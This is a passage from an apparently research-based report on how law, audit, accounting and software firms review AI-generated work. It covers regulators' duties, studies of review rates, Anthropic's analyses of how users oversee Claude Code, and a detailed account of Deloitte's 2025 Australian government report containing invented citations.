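The legal duties are stricter when a task is well structured. A lawyer who cites a single invented case has breached a clear standard. A lawyer who advises confidently on an untested clause and turns out to be wrong may have broken no rule, because competent lawyers can disagree. This is fair to the lawyer, but it could encourage firms to focus on checking citations because those checks are the easiest to prove they did.

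### Whether the responsible person can find the errors

A rule can hold a person responsible for errors without making that person better at finding them. In the earlier experiments, some consultants and recruiters accepted wrong recommendations even with bonuses at stake. A partner who has to approve forty pages by evening can make the same mistake, so the rule may mainly determine who is blamed.

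The High Court partly supported this objection. English lawyers already had plenty of guidance about false citations, and the court concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient". It called for practical measures from people who can change how lawyers work, such as managing partners and heads of chambers. In future cases, it will ask whether those leaders met their responsibilities.

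Holding managers responsible too is the best reply to the objection that a junior lawyer can't decide how many hours the firm allows for review or which tools it buys. Managers can decide these things, and if they share the responsibility, they have a reason to provide time, training and access to legal databases. Model Rule 5.1 and Rule 11's joint responsibility create similar incentives.

The FRC goes further by asking whether the reviewer is able to do the job. Reviewers must be competent to recognise likely errors, which may mean bringing in a specialist. They may also need to form their own view to compare with the tool's output. If reviewers may not reliably find a tool's errors, the FRC treats that as a reason for the firm to control the tool more tightly.

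This reply is convincing for citations, since nearly any lawyer with time and a database can find a false one. It is weaker for an impairment forecast or advice on an untested clause, where a competent reviewer with enough time may still miss the problem. The FRC explains in detail how to test a tool, but sets no comparable test for the people who review its output. At inspections, a regulator could ask firms to report how many deliberately planted errors their reviewers found.

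## Workplace data and surveys: how firms divide the checking

Records of ordinary work are a better guide than rules to how much checking people do, because software often logs who changed an entry or approved a document. The most detailed records come from bookkeeping and software development. These jobs differ from giving legal advice or auditing a company, but people in them also have to decide how closely to check AI output while other work is waiting.

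### Bookkeeping software that rates its own confidence

In *Human and AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants using software that suggests how to classify each transaction and gives a confidence score. They analysed hundreds of thousands of entries from 79 small and midsize firms and surveyed 277 accountants, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Almost all respondents used the software of the company that supplied the data, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so the survey sample wasn't typical of the profession.

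Accountants with AI finished each month's accounts 7.5 days sooner than those without it (the average was about three weeks after the end of the month). They also sorted transactions into 12% more categories, which made the accounts more detailed. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of payroll costs split into bonuses, benefits and meals. Heavy users of AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours less in a 40-hour week. They reported spending more time on quality assurance and talking to clients.

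Neither speed nor detail measures accuracy. An accountant can keep detailed accounts and still record a client dinner under staff meals, or finish early by checking less. The accountants also chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have been better organised. Choi and Xie (2024), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, avoided that problem in a small pilot experiment by randomly giving some participants AI assistance. Those participants classified transactions faster and more accurately than the others. Choi and Xie also registered a larger experiment with about 300 accountants, which was still unfinished in April 2025.

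More experienced accountants gave AI slightly more of the well-structured work of classifying transactions and kept slightly more of the accruals for themselves. An accrual records income or a cost in the month it belongs to, before any money has moved, and the accountant often has to estimate the amount. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for classification and 3% less for accruals.

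Experienced accountants also stepped in more often when the software's confidence was low. Murray reports that junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. The difference may be that experienced accountants understand the confidence scores better, but the study didn't establish this.

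Stepping in when the software's confidence is low makes sense because the reviewer has fewer right answers to change by mistake. Suppose the software is right on 60% of the entries it flags as uncertain. An accountant who corrects half of the wrong ones improves the accounts unless they change more than a third of the right ones. If the software is right on 95% of the other entries, an accountant who corrects half of the wrong ones makes the accounts worse if they change more than about 2.6% of the right ones.

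A firm could therefore send the uncertain entries to its most experienced accountants. Someone would still have to check a sample of the confident entries, in case the software is wrong about an unusual client.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. A colleague normally reviews each change before it becomes part of the product, much as a manager reads an associate's draft.

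The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Share of changes at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
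|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The last two columns apply the percentages to 100 changes in early 2025 and 310 at the end, assuming the starting percentages held in early 2025. On that assumption, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before. A manager who counted only those reviews would think checking had increased, even though nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

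The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or hadn't read it at all.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. This suggests that the sheer number of changes reduced human review, which fits Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, where busy reviewers let riskier drafts through. But the company had also introduced AI reviewers, so people may have decided that some changes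 no longer needed their attention.

The available measures didn't show any damage to code quality. Developers sometimes undo a change after finding that it causes problems, and the share of changes reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects that surface later and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of reversals per developer also rose by about 40%, even though the share fell, because the number of changes rose by 80%.

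Professional firms should be cautious about being reassured by this result, because software developers can run automatic tests before they release a change and can often undo it afterwards. A client who has signed a bad lease on a lawyer's advice will find it harder to get out of.

Late in the study, the company began approving some changes after an AI review alone, which amounts to a release rule. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. A law firm could do the same with AI-drafted contracts, recording for each one whether a lawyer opened the source documents and what the lawyer changed.

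### Whether other organisations show the same pattern

One company unusually keen on AI may not be representative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of changes showed signs of AI use. People generally reviewed fewer changes where there was more evidence of automation, and AI-assisted changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review.

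That 8-point gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Review rates were lowest for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently because they run many AI agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes by the end, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so some of these people were already working with little review before AI could have been the reason.

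Open-source projects, which publish their code and often accept changes from volunteers, have even less recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes that AI agents wrote in popular projects. AI agents also wrote 72% of the review comments on such changes. The share of changes that no person checked could be lower than 61%, because maintainers may have read some without recording it, or higher, because AI agents may have been the only reviewers of others.

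In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted code changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Changes by contributors who owned little of the project's code were accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than those by core members. A professional firm would want to check newcomers' work more closely, since someone new to a client's affairs is less likely to notice when an AI draft gets them wrong. However, these contributors may have been making smaller or safer changes, and volunteers owe no duty of care to a client.

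### How people supervise AI agents

Review records cover finished work, so to see how people oversee an agent while it is working, researchers need logs of when users approve, interrupt or redirect it. Anthropic has published two analyses of such logs from Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic sells the product, and outsiders cannot easily check the logs.

The first analysis, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they didn't step in much more often. They may have learned which tasks were safe to leave alone, or they may have grown complacent because nothing had gone wrong yet. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many errors the users missed.

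Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when customers build their own agents on its models, it analyses only single actions and can't reconstruct how they fit together. A law firm that builds a research agent on these models therefore can't rely on Anthropic to tell it whether its lawyers are using the control points properly. The firm would have to keep its own logs of what the agent proposed, how long the lawyer took to answer and whether the lawyer changed anything.

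The second analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division makes sense for oversight, since the earlier engineering example suggested that people help most by correcting how a system interprets a problem. But the choice of method can also change the answer, as it did for the analysts whose agents had hidden preferences.

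Anthropic also used Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Experts got more work from each instruction than novices did, so they had more to check.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the agent per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

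A session counted as troubled when there was clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test. It counted as a verified success when the user seemed to have achieved the goal and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, so a supervisor may need working knowledge of the subject more than a specialist's mastery.

The link between expertise and success is partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, then judged success from the same transcripts. People who check well would therefore tend to count as experts, and a session that went well might make its user look more expert. The study also has no record of what happened to the work afterwards. If a lawyer builds a tool to find missing clauses and it passes its tests, the session could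 count as a success even if the tool later misses a clause.

### What auditors say about checking

Surveys can reach professions that keep no detailed record of checking, but they measure what people say. The research firm IDC surveyed 1,005 people in audit and accounting for Caseware (2026), a company that sells software to auditors. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 64% said professionals should always validate AI outputs they rely on to reach professional conclusions.

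The question asked what professionals should do, so the answers don't show how many of the 64% always validate AI output themselves. The word "validate" also covers anything from redoing an analysis to glancing at it. Some of the other 36% may favour lighter review for a well-tested tool whose errors would do little harm, which the FRC allows, so their answers don't necessarily reflect carelessness.

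Accountants Daily's *Human validation essential as practitioners embrace AI* reports that 66% of respondents were at firms with at least a pilot AI project under way. More than half agreed that AI tools can improve audit quality, though that is also an opinion about what the tools can do.

In Choi and Xie's survey, 62% of accountants were worried about errors in AI-generated work, but the study's records show that accountants tended to follow the AI system's suggestions on uncertain transactions. This suggests that worrying about errors is not enough to make people overrule the software. The comparison is rough because the two results come partly from different people. Following an uncertain suggestion can also be reasonable when the accountant has no better idea.

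The software company measured success by the number of completed changes, which kept rising while the share of changes that a person reviewed fell by 21 percentage points. An audit firm that asks its staff every year whether they check AI output could miss a similar decline.

### How the largest UK audit firms control their tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how six firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) decide which tools their auditors may use. All six certify tools before releasing them, and they involve specialists in audit method as well as technical staff. The review covers all automated audit tools, including older data analysis programs, and describes the firms' practices in 2024. It doesn't identify which firm followed which practice.

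| Practice | Firms, out of six |
|---|---|
| State a tool's limitations or restrictions on its certification form | 2 |
| Require each tool's owner to confirm every year that its certification is up to date | 2 |
| Certify every tool again at least once every three years | 1 |
| Compare how often auditors use key tools with a target | 1 |
| Formally measure how tools affect audit quality | 0 |

The other four firms said they explain a tool's limits in training and guidance instead. That can work, but an auditor who opens the tool two years after the training may not remember, for example, that it was never tested on banks.

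The last row matters most for checking. The firms that did monitor their tools mainly counted how many teams used the most common ones, typically to manage licences. A high count could mean that auditors find the tool useful or that they trust it too much. The FRC encourages firms to start measuring the tools' effect on quality. Firms could do this by recording every correction reviewers make to a tool's output and by planting a few errors each year to see how many reviewers find.

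Most of the firms put every centrally approved tool through the same certification process, whatever its risk. Treatment differed mainly by how widely a tool was used. A central team tested the tools that many audits shared, while individual audit teams tested those they had built for a single client. Some firms also let a tool skip central testing if only a few teams used it. The forms for these local tests sometimes didn't make clear whether teams had to complete them.

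This division saves effort, because a fault in a shared tool can affect hundreds of audits. But an auditor is more likely to build a special tool for an unusual client, so the least familiar work may get the least independent testing. A firm could reduce that risk by having a specialist from outside the team check any special tool that supports a significant judgement, even one that will be used only once.

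Some firms first try new tools on lower-risk audits of companies that are neither listed on a stock exchange nor otherwise of special public importance, where an error does less harm. But these audits may also contain fewer difficult judgements, so a tool that does well on them could still fail on a large bank's audit. The firm would need a second trial on harder audits, with auditors doing their usual work alongside the tool until they know how the results compare.

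By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). FRC inspectors had seen little of this in the audits they examined, and more often found AI being used to score transactions for risk or match evidence. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI, which should provide more current information than the 2024 answers.

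The same annual review reports that inspectors still find problems in areas that need significant judgement, including impairment, valuation and provisions. The inspectors saw little generative AI, so it can't explain most of these problems. Experienced people working without AI also miss things on ill-structured tasks, and a firm that wants to know whether AI makes its audits worse has to compare audits done with AI against the record of those done without it.

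### Whether juniors will learn to review

Associates have traditionally learned to review work by doing it themselves. An associate who has matched invoices for two years knows where the mistakes usually are. If AI does the matching, the firm saves that work but may later have a manager who has never made those mistakes and doesn't know where to look for them.

Choi and Xie found that experienced accountants were better at knowing when to step in. But those accountants had learned bookkeeping before generative AI existed, so the study can't show whether ten years of working with AI would teach the same skill. As MIT Sloan notes, the research leaves open how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

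The Minnesota trial with law students is more encouraging, since those who used AI for a first memo wrote better second memos without it. But the students could consult the first memo, and the trial lasted hours rather than years. Anthropic's finding that most of the benefit comes with a working knowledge of the subject is also encouraging. Firms still have to get associates past the novice stage, but the finding suggests they don't have to turn every associate into a specialist before that person can supervise an AI system.

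Feedback is another part of the training that could disappear. When a senior colleague comments on a draft, the author learns what to look for next time. At the software company, the share of changes that got a written comment from a person fell by almost half. Juniors learn little when their work is approved without comment, even if the work was good. An associate may also pay less attention to corrections of an AI draft than to corrections of their own writing.

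Firms don't appear confident that they can handle the change. In the IDC survey, 72% of respondents described themselves as at most moderately prepared to retrain staff for AI, though this overstates their concern because it includes those who felt moderately prepared. The FRC expects AI to change audit firms' training, recruitment and staffing structures, and it reports that some firms now look for curiosity and a willingness to question when they hire. Those qualities may help an auditor notice that something is wrong, but the auditor still needs to know what a reasonable discount rate looks like.

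A firm could test two kinds of training on its recruits. It might randomly assign half to draft by hand for their first six months and half to review AI drafts from the start, with a senior colleague explaining what they missed. After a year, both groups would review the same files with planted errors, including omissions and unsupported judgements. If the second group found as many errors as the first, the firm could reduce hand drafting and still train capable reviewers.

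## Published failures: what went wrong in the checking

A firm that plants errors learns where its reviewers are weak, but outsiders rarely see such evidence. When a professional firm's AI error becomes public, outsiders usually learn what was wrong and who noticed it, but not which checks missed it. Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is an exception, because two government departments released their emails and letters about it under freedom of information law.

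### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that enforces the conditions people must meet to keep certain welfare payments. The work included comparing the system's computer code with legislation and policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report, with recommendations, on 4 July.

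On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about several suspicious sources that a welfare academic had noticed, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released. The Final Report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that didn't appear to exist, and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney.

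Five days later the journalist raised a worse problem. The report quoted a Federal Court judge on who has to prove that a welfare debt is owed, but the quoted words were not in the judge's orders in the case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders, which do not exist. It also misspelled the judge's name and gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated migration dispute. A second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes the follow-up enquiry.

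Deloitte explained how it had used AI in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed to one use, the analysis of the system's code, after Deloitte set out the process, the risks and the precautions. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI for two tasks that it described as "publishing related":

- The team pasted in a prepared summary of the Amato case and asked for a shorter one.
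- It pasted in the complete source list and the draft citations, and asked the tool to complete the citations in the required style.

The second task is partly ambiguous. A style guide settles the punctuation, but not what "complete" means when a draft citation lacks a title or page number. A careful assistant would look up the missing detail or leave a gap, while a language model may make up plausible details.

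Deloitte had assessed the risks of using AI for work that sounded difficult, but the errors that came to light were in seemingly clerical work. A firm that approves AI use project by project can easily miss clerical uses, because an associate tidying footnotes with AI may not think it needs approval.

The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Current models may invent fewer sources, so the case is more useful as evidence about checking than about how often AI makes this mistake.

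### How the errors got past the checks

| When | Who checked | What they found | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Deloitte's team | Some errors in the AI output | The invented works and the invented quotation |
| 1 July 2025 | The client, reading a draft | Nine problems with links and three with page numbers | The invented works |
| 22 August | Deloitte, after the journalist's first enquiry | Errors in the sources that the journalist had named | The invented quotation |
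| By 2 September | Deloitte, in a review of both documents | Further errors | Not known |
| By 26 September | A review under Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer | Wrong citations and errors in the summary of the court case | At least some of what the client corrected in February 2026 |

In the client's July check, an official opened links in the footnotes and listed those that didn't work, often because a stray space had split the address. This kind of check works well on human mistakes, since people mistype addresses. But the invented books and the Adams article had no links in the Final Report, so the official had nothing to open. The official was also listing only formatting problems and had no particular reason to suspect that a source was invented.

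The citations looked careful too. The Final Report cited one of Crawford's nonexistent books in six footnotes and gave a different range of pages each time. A manager who sees "pages 112–15" in an associate's draft will normally assume that somebody consulted the book, but a page number in AI output isn't evidence that anyone did.

Deloitte has given differing accounts of its own first check. In the September letter, it wrote that its staff were trained to review outputs against source materials, and that the team had reviewed the output before using it and corrected some errors but not all. In a formal apology on 14 October, the firm's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Both accounts can be true if the team read the output without looking up the sources. This is the most likely explanation for the Crawford books,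 since anyone who looked for them would not have found them.

Two simple comparisons would probably have caught the worst errors before delivery. Deloitte had given the tool a complete source list, so a program could have flagged every work in the footnotes that wasn't on it. A program could also have flagged any quotation in the shortened summary that wasn't in the longer one. If the longer summary already contained the false quotation, only someone who opened the court's orders would have found it.

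### A correction made in an afternoon

The department asked Deloitte to respond to the first enquiry by the end of the same day, and Deloitte replied by letter at 8:35 that evening. It confirmed errors in the named sources but said they were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and didn't affect the report's substance. Five days later, the journalist found the false quotation in the body of the report. Deloitte eventually rewrote that passage.

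A firm under this kind of pressure can check four named sources in an afternoon, but it can't establish in that time that a report with at least 141 footnotes has no other errors. When one invented source turns up, it is sensible to assume that the tool could have gone wrong wherever it was used. The theory section describes this kind of linked error, in which one bad prompt can spoil a whole batch.

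Deloitte's replacement sources are also odd, given that it had told the journalist that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", which suggests a typing problem. It replaced the missing Adams article, supposedly about lessons from the social security system, with an Adams article about the office of Australia's information commissioner, and added a second article by two other scholars. In all six footnotes to the missing Crawford book, it cited one co-written chapter instead, without page numbers.

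Perhaps the team had read these works and the tool garbled them, or perhaps somebody started with the sentence in the report and looked for a real publication to support it. It is hard for an outsider to tell which happened, but a reviewer inside the firm could ask for the notes or the copy of the source that the author used when writing the sentence.

Region reports that the updated report appeared on 3 October, a Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. Another version replaced it on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't describe the corrections, so they may have had nothing to do with AI.

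### What a source-by-source check still missed

After the news coverage, the client checked both documents reference by reference. Its first list, apparently for the Statement of Assurance, has 45 entries, and the reviewers marked 13 of them for further review. Five of the 13 were works that the reviewers couldn't find or that don't exist. The other eight had smaller faults, such as the wrong parliamentary committee, swapped authors' names, an outdated policy date or sections of an Act with no content.

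A work that a reviewer can't find may still be real. One of the five was a 2020 government factsheet, which the department responsible may have taken offline. Someone would have to ask that department before calling the factsheet a hallucination.

The longer list, for the Final Report, covers at least four footnotes that cite an Ombudsman's report on welfare debts as number 3 of 2017. The reviewers worked out that it was number 2 and flagged the mistake in two of the footnotes, but marked two others "Accurate". Four footnotes are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a team can miss an error it catches elsewhere in the same report.

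Judging by other entries, the reason seems to be that the reviewers confirmed that the works existed without comparing every detail, which was reasonable given that invented works were the immediate worry. The lists mark one Carney article as accurate both when it is cited to the Monash University Law Review and when it is cited to the UNSW Law Journal Forum. They do the same for a piece on Dutch social assistance, cited once as a book chapter and once as a journal article. In each case at least one citation is probably wrong.

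One footnote that they marked accurate ends with the department's web domain three times in a row, each followed by "+2". These look like source labels copied from a chatbot's answer. A reader who recognized such labels would have had an immediate reason to check the surrounding footnotes, and firms could teach people to recognize them in a few minutes.

### The refund and the value of the missing check

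News reports describe the refund in different ways, but in its letter of 8 September the department asked for the final instalment back, A$97,587.11 including tax. It said the report hadn't met professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000. The Greens (2025), an Australian political party, report that finance officials told a Senate hearing the figure was A$97,587.

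The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the government procurement notice that CFO Dive cites. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives A$439,000. Deloitte therefore returned about 22% of the price.

Even the smaller sum would have justified a proper check. If a junior consultant needs three minutes to look up each of 141 footnotes and costs the firm A$500 an hour (both figures are invented), the whole check takes about seven hours and costs roughly A$3,500. Assuming the check finds every false source, it is worth doing if the chance of losing the last instalment because of a false source is above 3.6%. This calculation leaves out the weeks of rework, the apology and any lost business.

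By December, Bloomberg Law reports, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, so the firm risked losing business. Senators also heard that the department was asking about the use of AI to cheat in exams at KPMG. The cheating didn't involve a client report, but it weakens the common defence, which Deloitte had used, that staff training is a safeguard. A firm can't rely on training if people can pass the test without learning the material.

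### What the client was told

Deloitte and its client also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the client knew "the nature and cause of the errors". The client objected that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. It asked Deloitte to correct the record in writing.

How much the client has to check depends on what caused the errors. If a consultant mistyped a few titles, the client only has to correct those, but if a language model completed the citations, the client has to suspect all of them and anything else the model touched. A client who is wrongly told that the errors were typos will therefore check too little.

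According to the Greens, finance officials admitted to the Senate that they had learned of the errors from the media. The contract had a clause on reporting significant events, but Deloitte argued that neither the errors nor the news coverage met the clause's definition. A client that wants to hear about AI errors would do better to name them in the contract than to rely on a general duty to report serious problems.

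The updated report discloses the agreed use of AI on the computer code. Deloitte didn't list a similar note about the citations when it described the changes, though it had acknowledged that AI caused errors in them. Disclosing only the approved uses can direct readers away from the part that most needs checking.

### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte has consistently maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That is plausible for findings that rest on the code, internal documents and interviews. If the team added academic sources to conclusions it had already reached, removing a false source would not change those conclusions. But in that case the conclusions never depended on the cited source, although readers would have assumed they did.

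The client worried that the errors could undermine the "substance and credibility" of the analysis. An invented source shows that a check Deloitte expected of its staff either didn't happen or didn't work. It doesn't prove that the code analysis is wrong, but a client would reasonably wonder about the checks it can't see.

The dispute over Carney's article is the closest this case comes to a question without an agreed answer. The report cited the article to support a recommendation for a more modular computer system. According to the journalist, the academic objected that Carney actually argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the objection "misguided", arguing that Carney criticises inflexible systems and that a modular one would allow more human assessment of complex cases.

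Correcting the article's title doesn't settle whether the article supports the recommendation. To judge that, a reviewer would have to read the article and understand the recommendation, and two careful readers might disagree. The false titles led to a refund, but the argument about what Carney meant had no visible consequence.

### When an opponent does the checking

Court documents face a check that consulting reports don't, because the other side has a reason to look up every case. The High Court's *Ayinde* judgment, which set out the duty to check legal research, dealt with two sets of false citations. In the first, a barrister relied on five cases that did not exist, which the opposing council's lawyers discovered when they tried to find them. The barrister denied using AI to write the document, so it is not certain where the false citations came from.

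In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with the help of AI, although clients normally rely on their solicitor for research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and many of the others were described inaccurately. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators but chose not to start contempt proceedings.

The failure resembles Deloitte's. Several people handled the documents, and each could have assumed that someone else had opened the sources. A record of who looked up each case would help, because the firm could see any gaps before sending the document out.

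An opposing lawyer is a useful last check but a poor substitute for an earlier one, because by the time they complain, the court and both parties have already lost time. They also have little reason to point out an omission that helps their own client, such as the AI system's failure to find a precedent that would hurt that client's case.

### Why an audit failure would be harder to see

An audit report for a large company cites almost nothing an outsider could look up. The firm keeps the evidence in a confidential audit file. If an AI tool misread a lease and the error affected the auditor's opinion, no academic or journalist could discover it by searching a library catalogue. An inspector might find it, or it might emerge in a lawsuit years after the company ran into trouble.

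FRC inspectors have so far seen little generative AI in the audits they examine, so they have had few chances to find errors in its output. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that auditors catch their AI errors. It would also be wrong to assume that audit has the same rate of undetected invented sources as consulting, because much audit work compares figures with documents already in the file.

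### Which errors become public

Anyone with an internet connection can show that a book doesn't exist, even without knowing welfare law or computer code, and the supposed author can confirm it in one email. Poor advice is much harder to prove, because the critic needs the client's files and enough expertise to argue that a competent adviser would have decided differently.

In its footnotes, Deloitte's Statement of Assurance cites academic sources as well as interview records and internal documents described as "held on file". The client marked the citations to these records and documents accurate and noted that some were not public. Deloitte probably based its findings more on them than on the academic works, but outsiders can't check any of them.

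Suppose 1,000 AI-assisted reports include 20 with invented sources and 100 with badly reasoned advice. If outsiders expose half of the reports with invented sources and 1% of those with bad advice, the public record will contain ten scandals about citations and one about advice, although bad advice was five times as common. A firm that designed its checks around these scandals would put most of its effort into the less common problem.

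Public cases tend to involve governments and courts, even if private clients receive just as many mistakes. Deloitte's report was public because a government had commissioned it, and an expert in the field happened to read it closely. A private company that pays for a similar report may keep it confidential, and may prefer a quiet refund if it finds an error.

Counting such cases can't give an error rate either, because nobody publishes the total number of AI-assisted reports. Ten exposed reports would be 1% of 1,000 but only 0.01% of 100,000. A rising count could mean that AI is making more errors, that firms are using it more, or that more people have started looking for errors.
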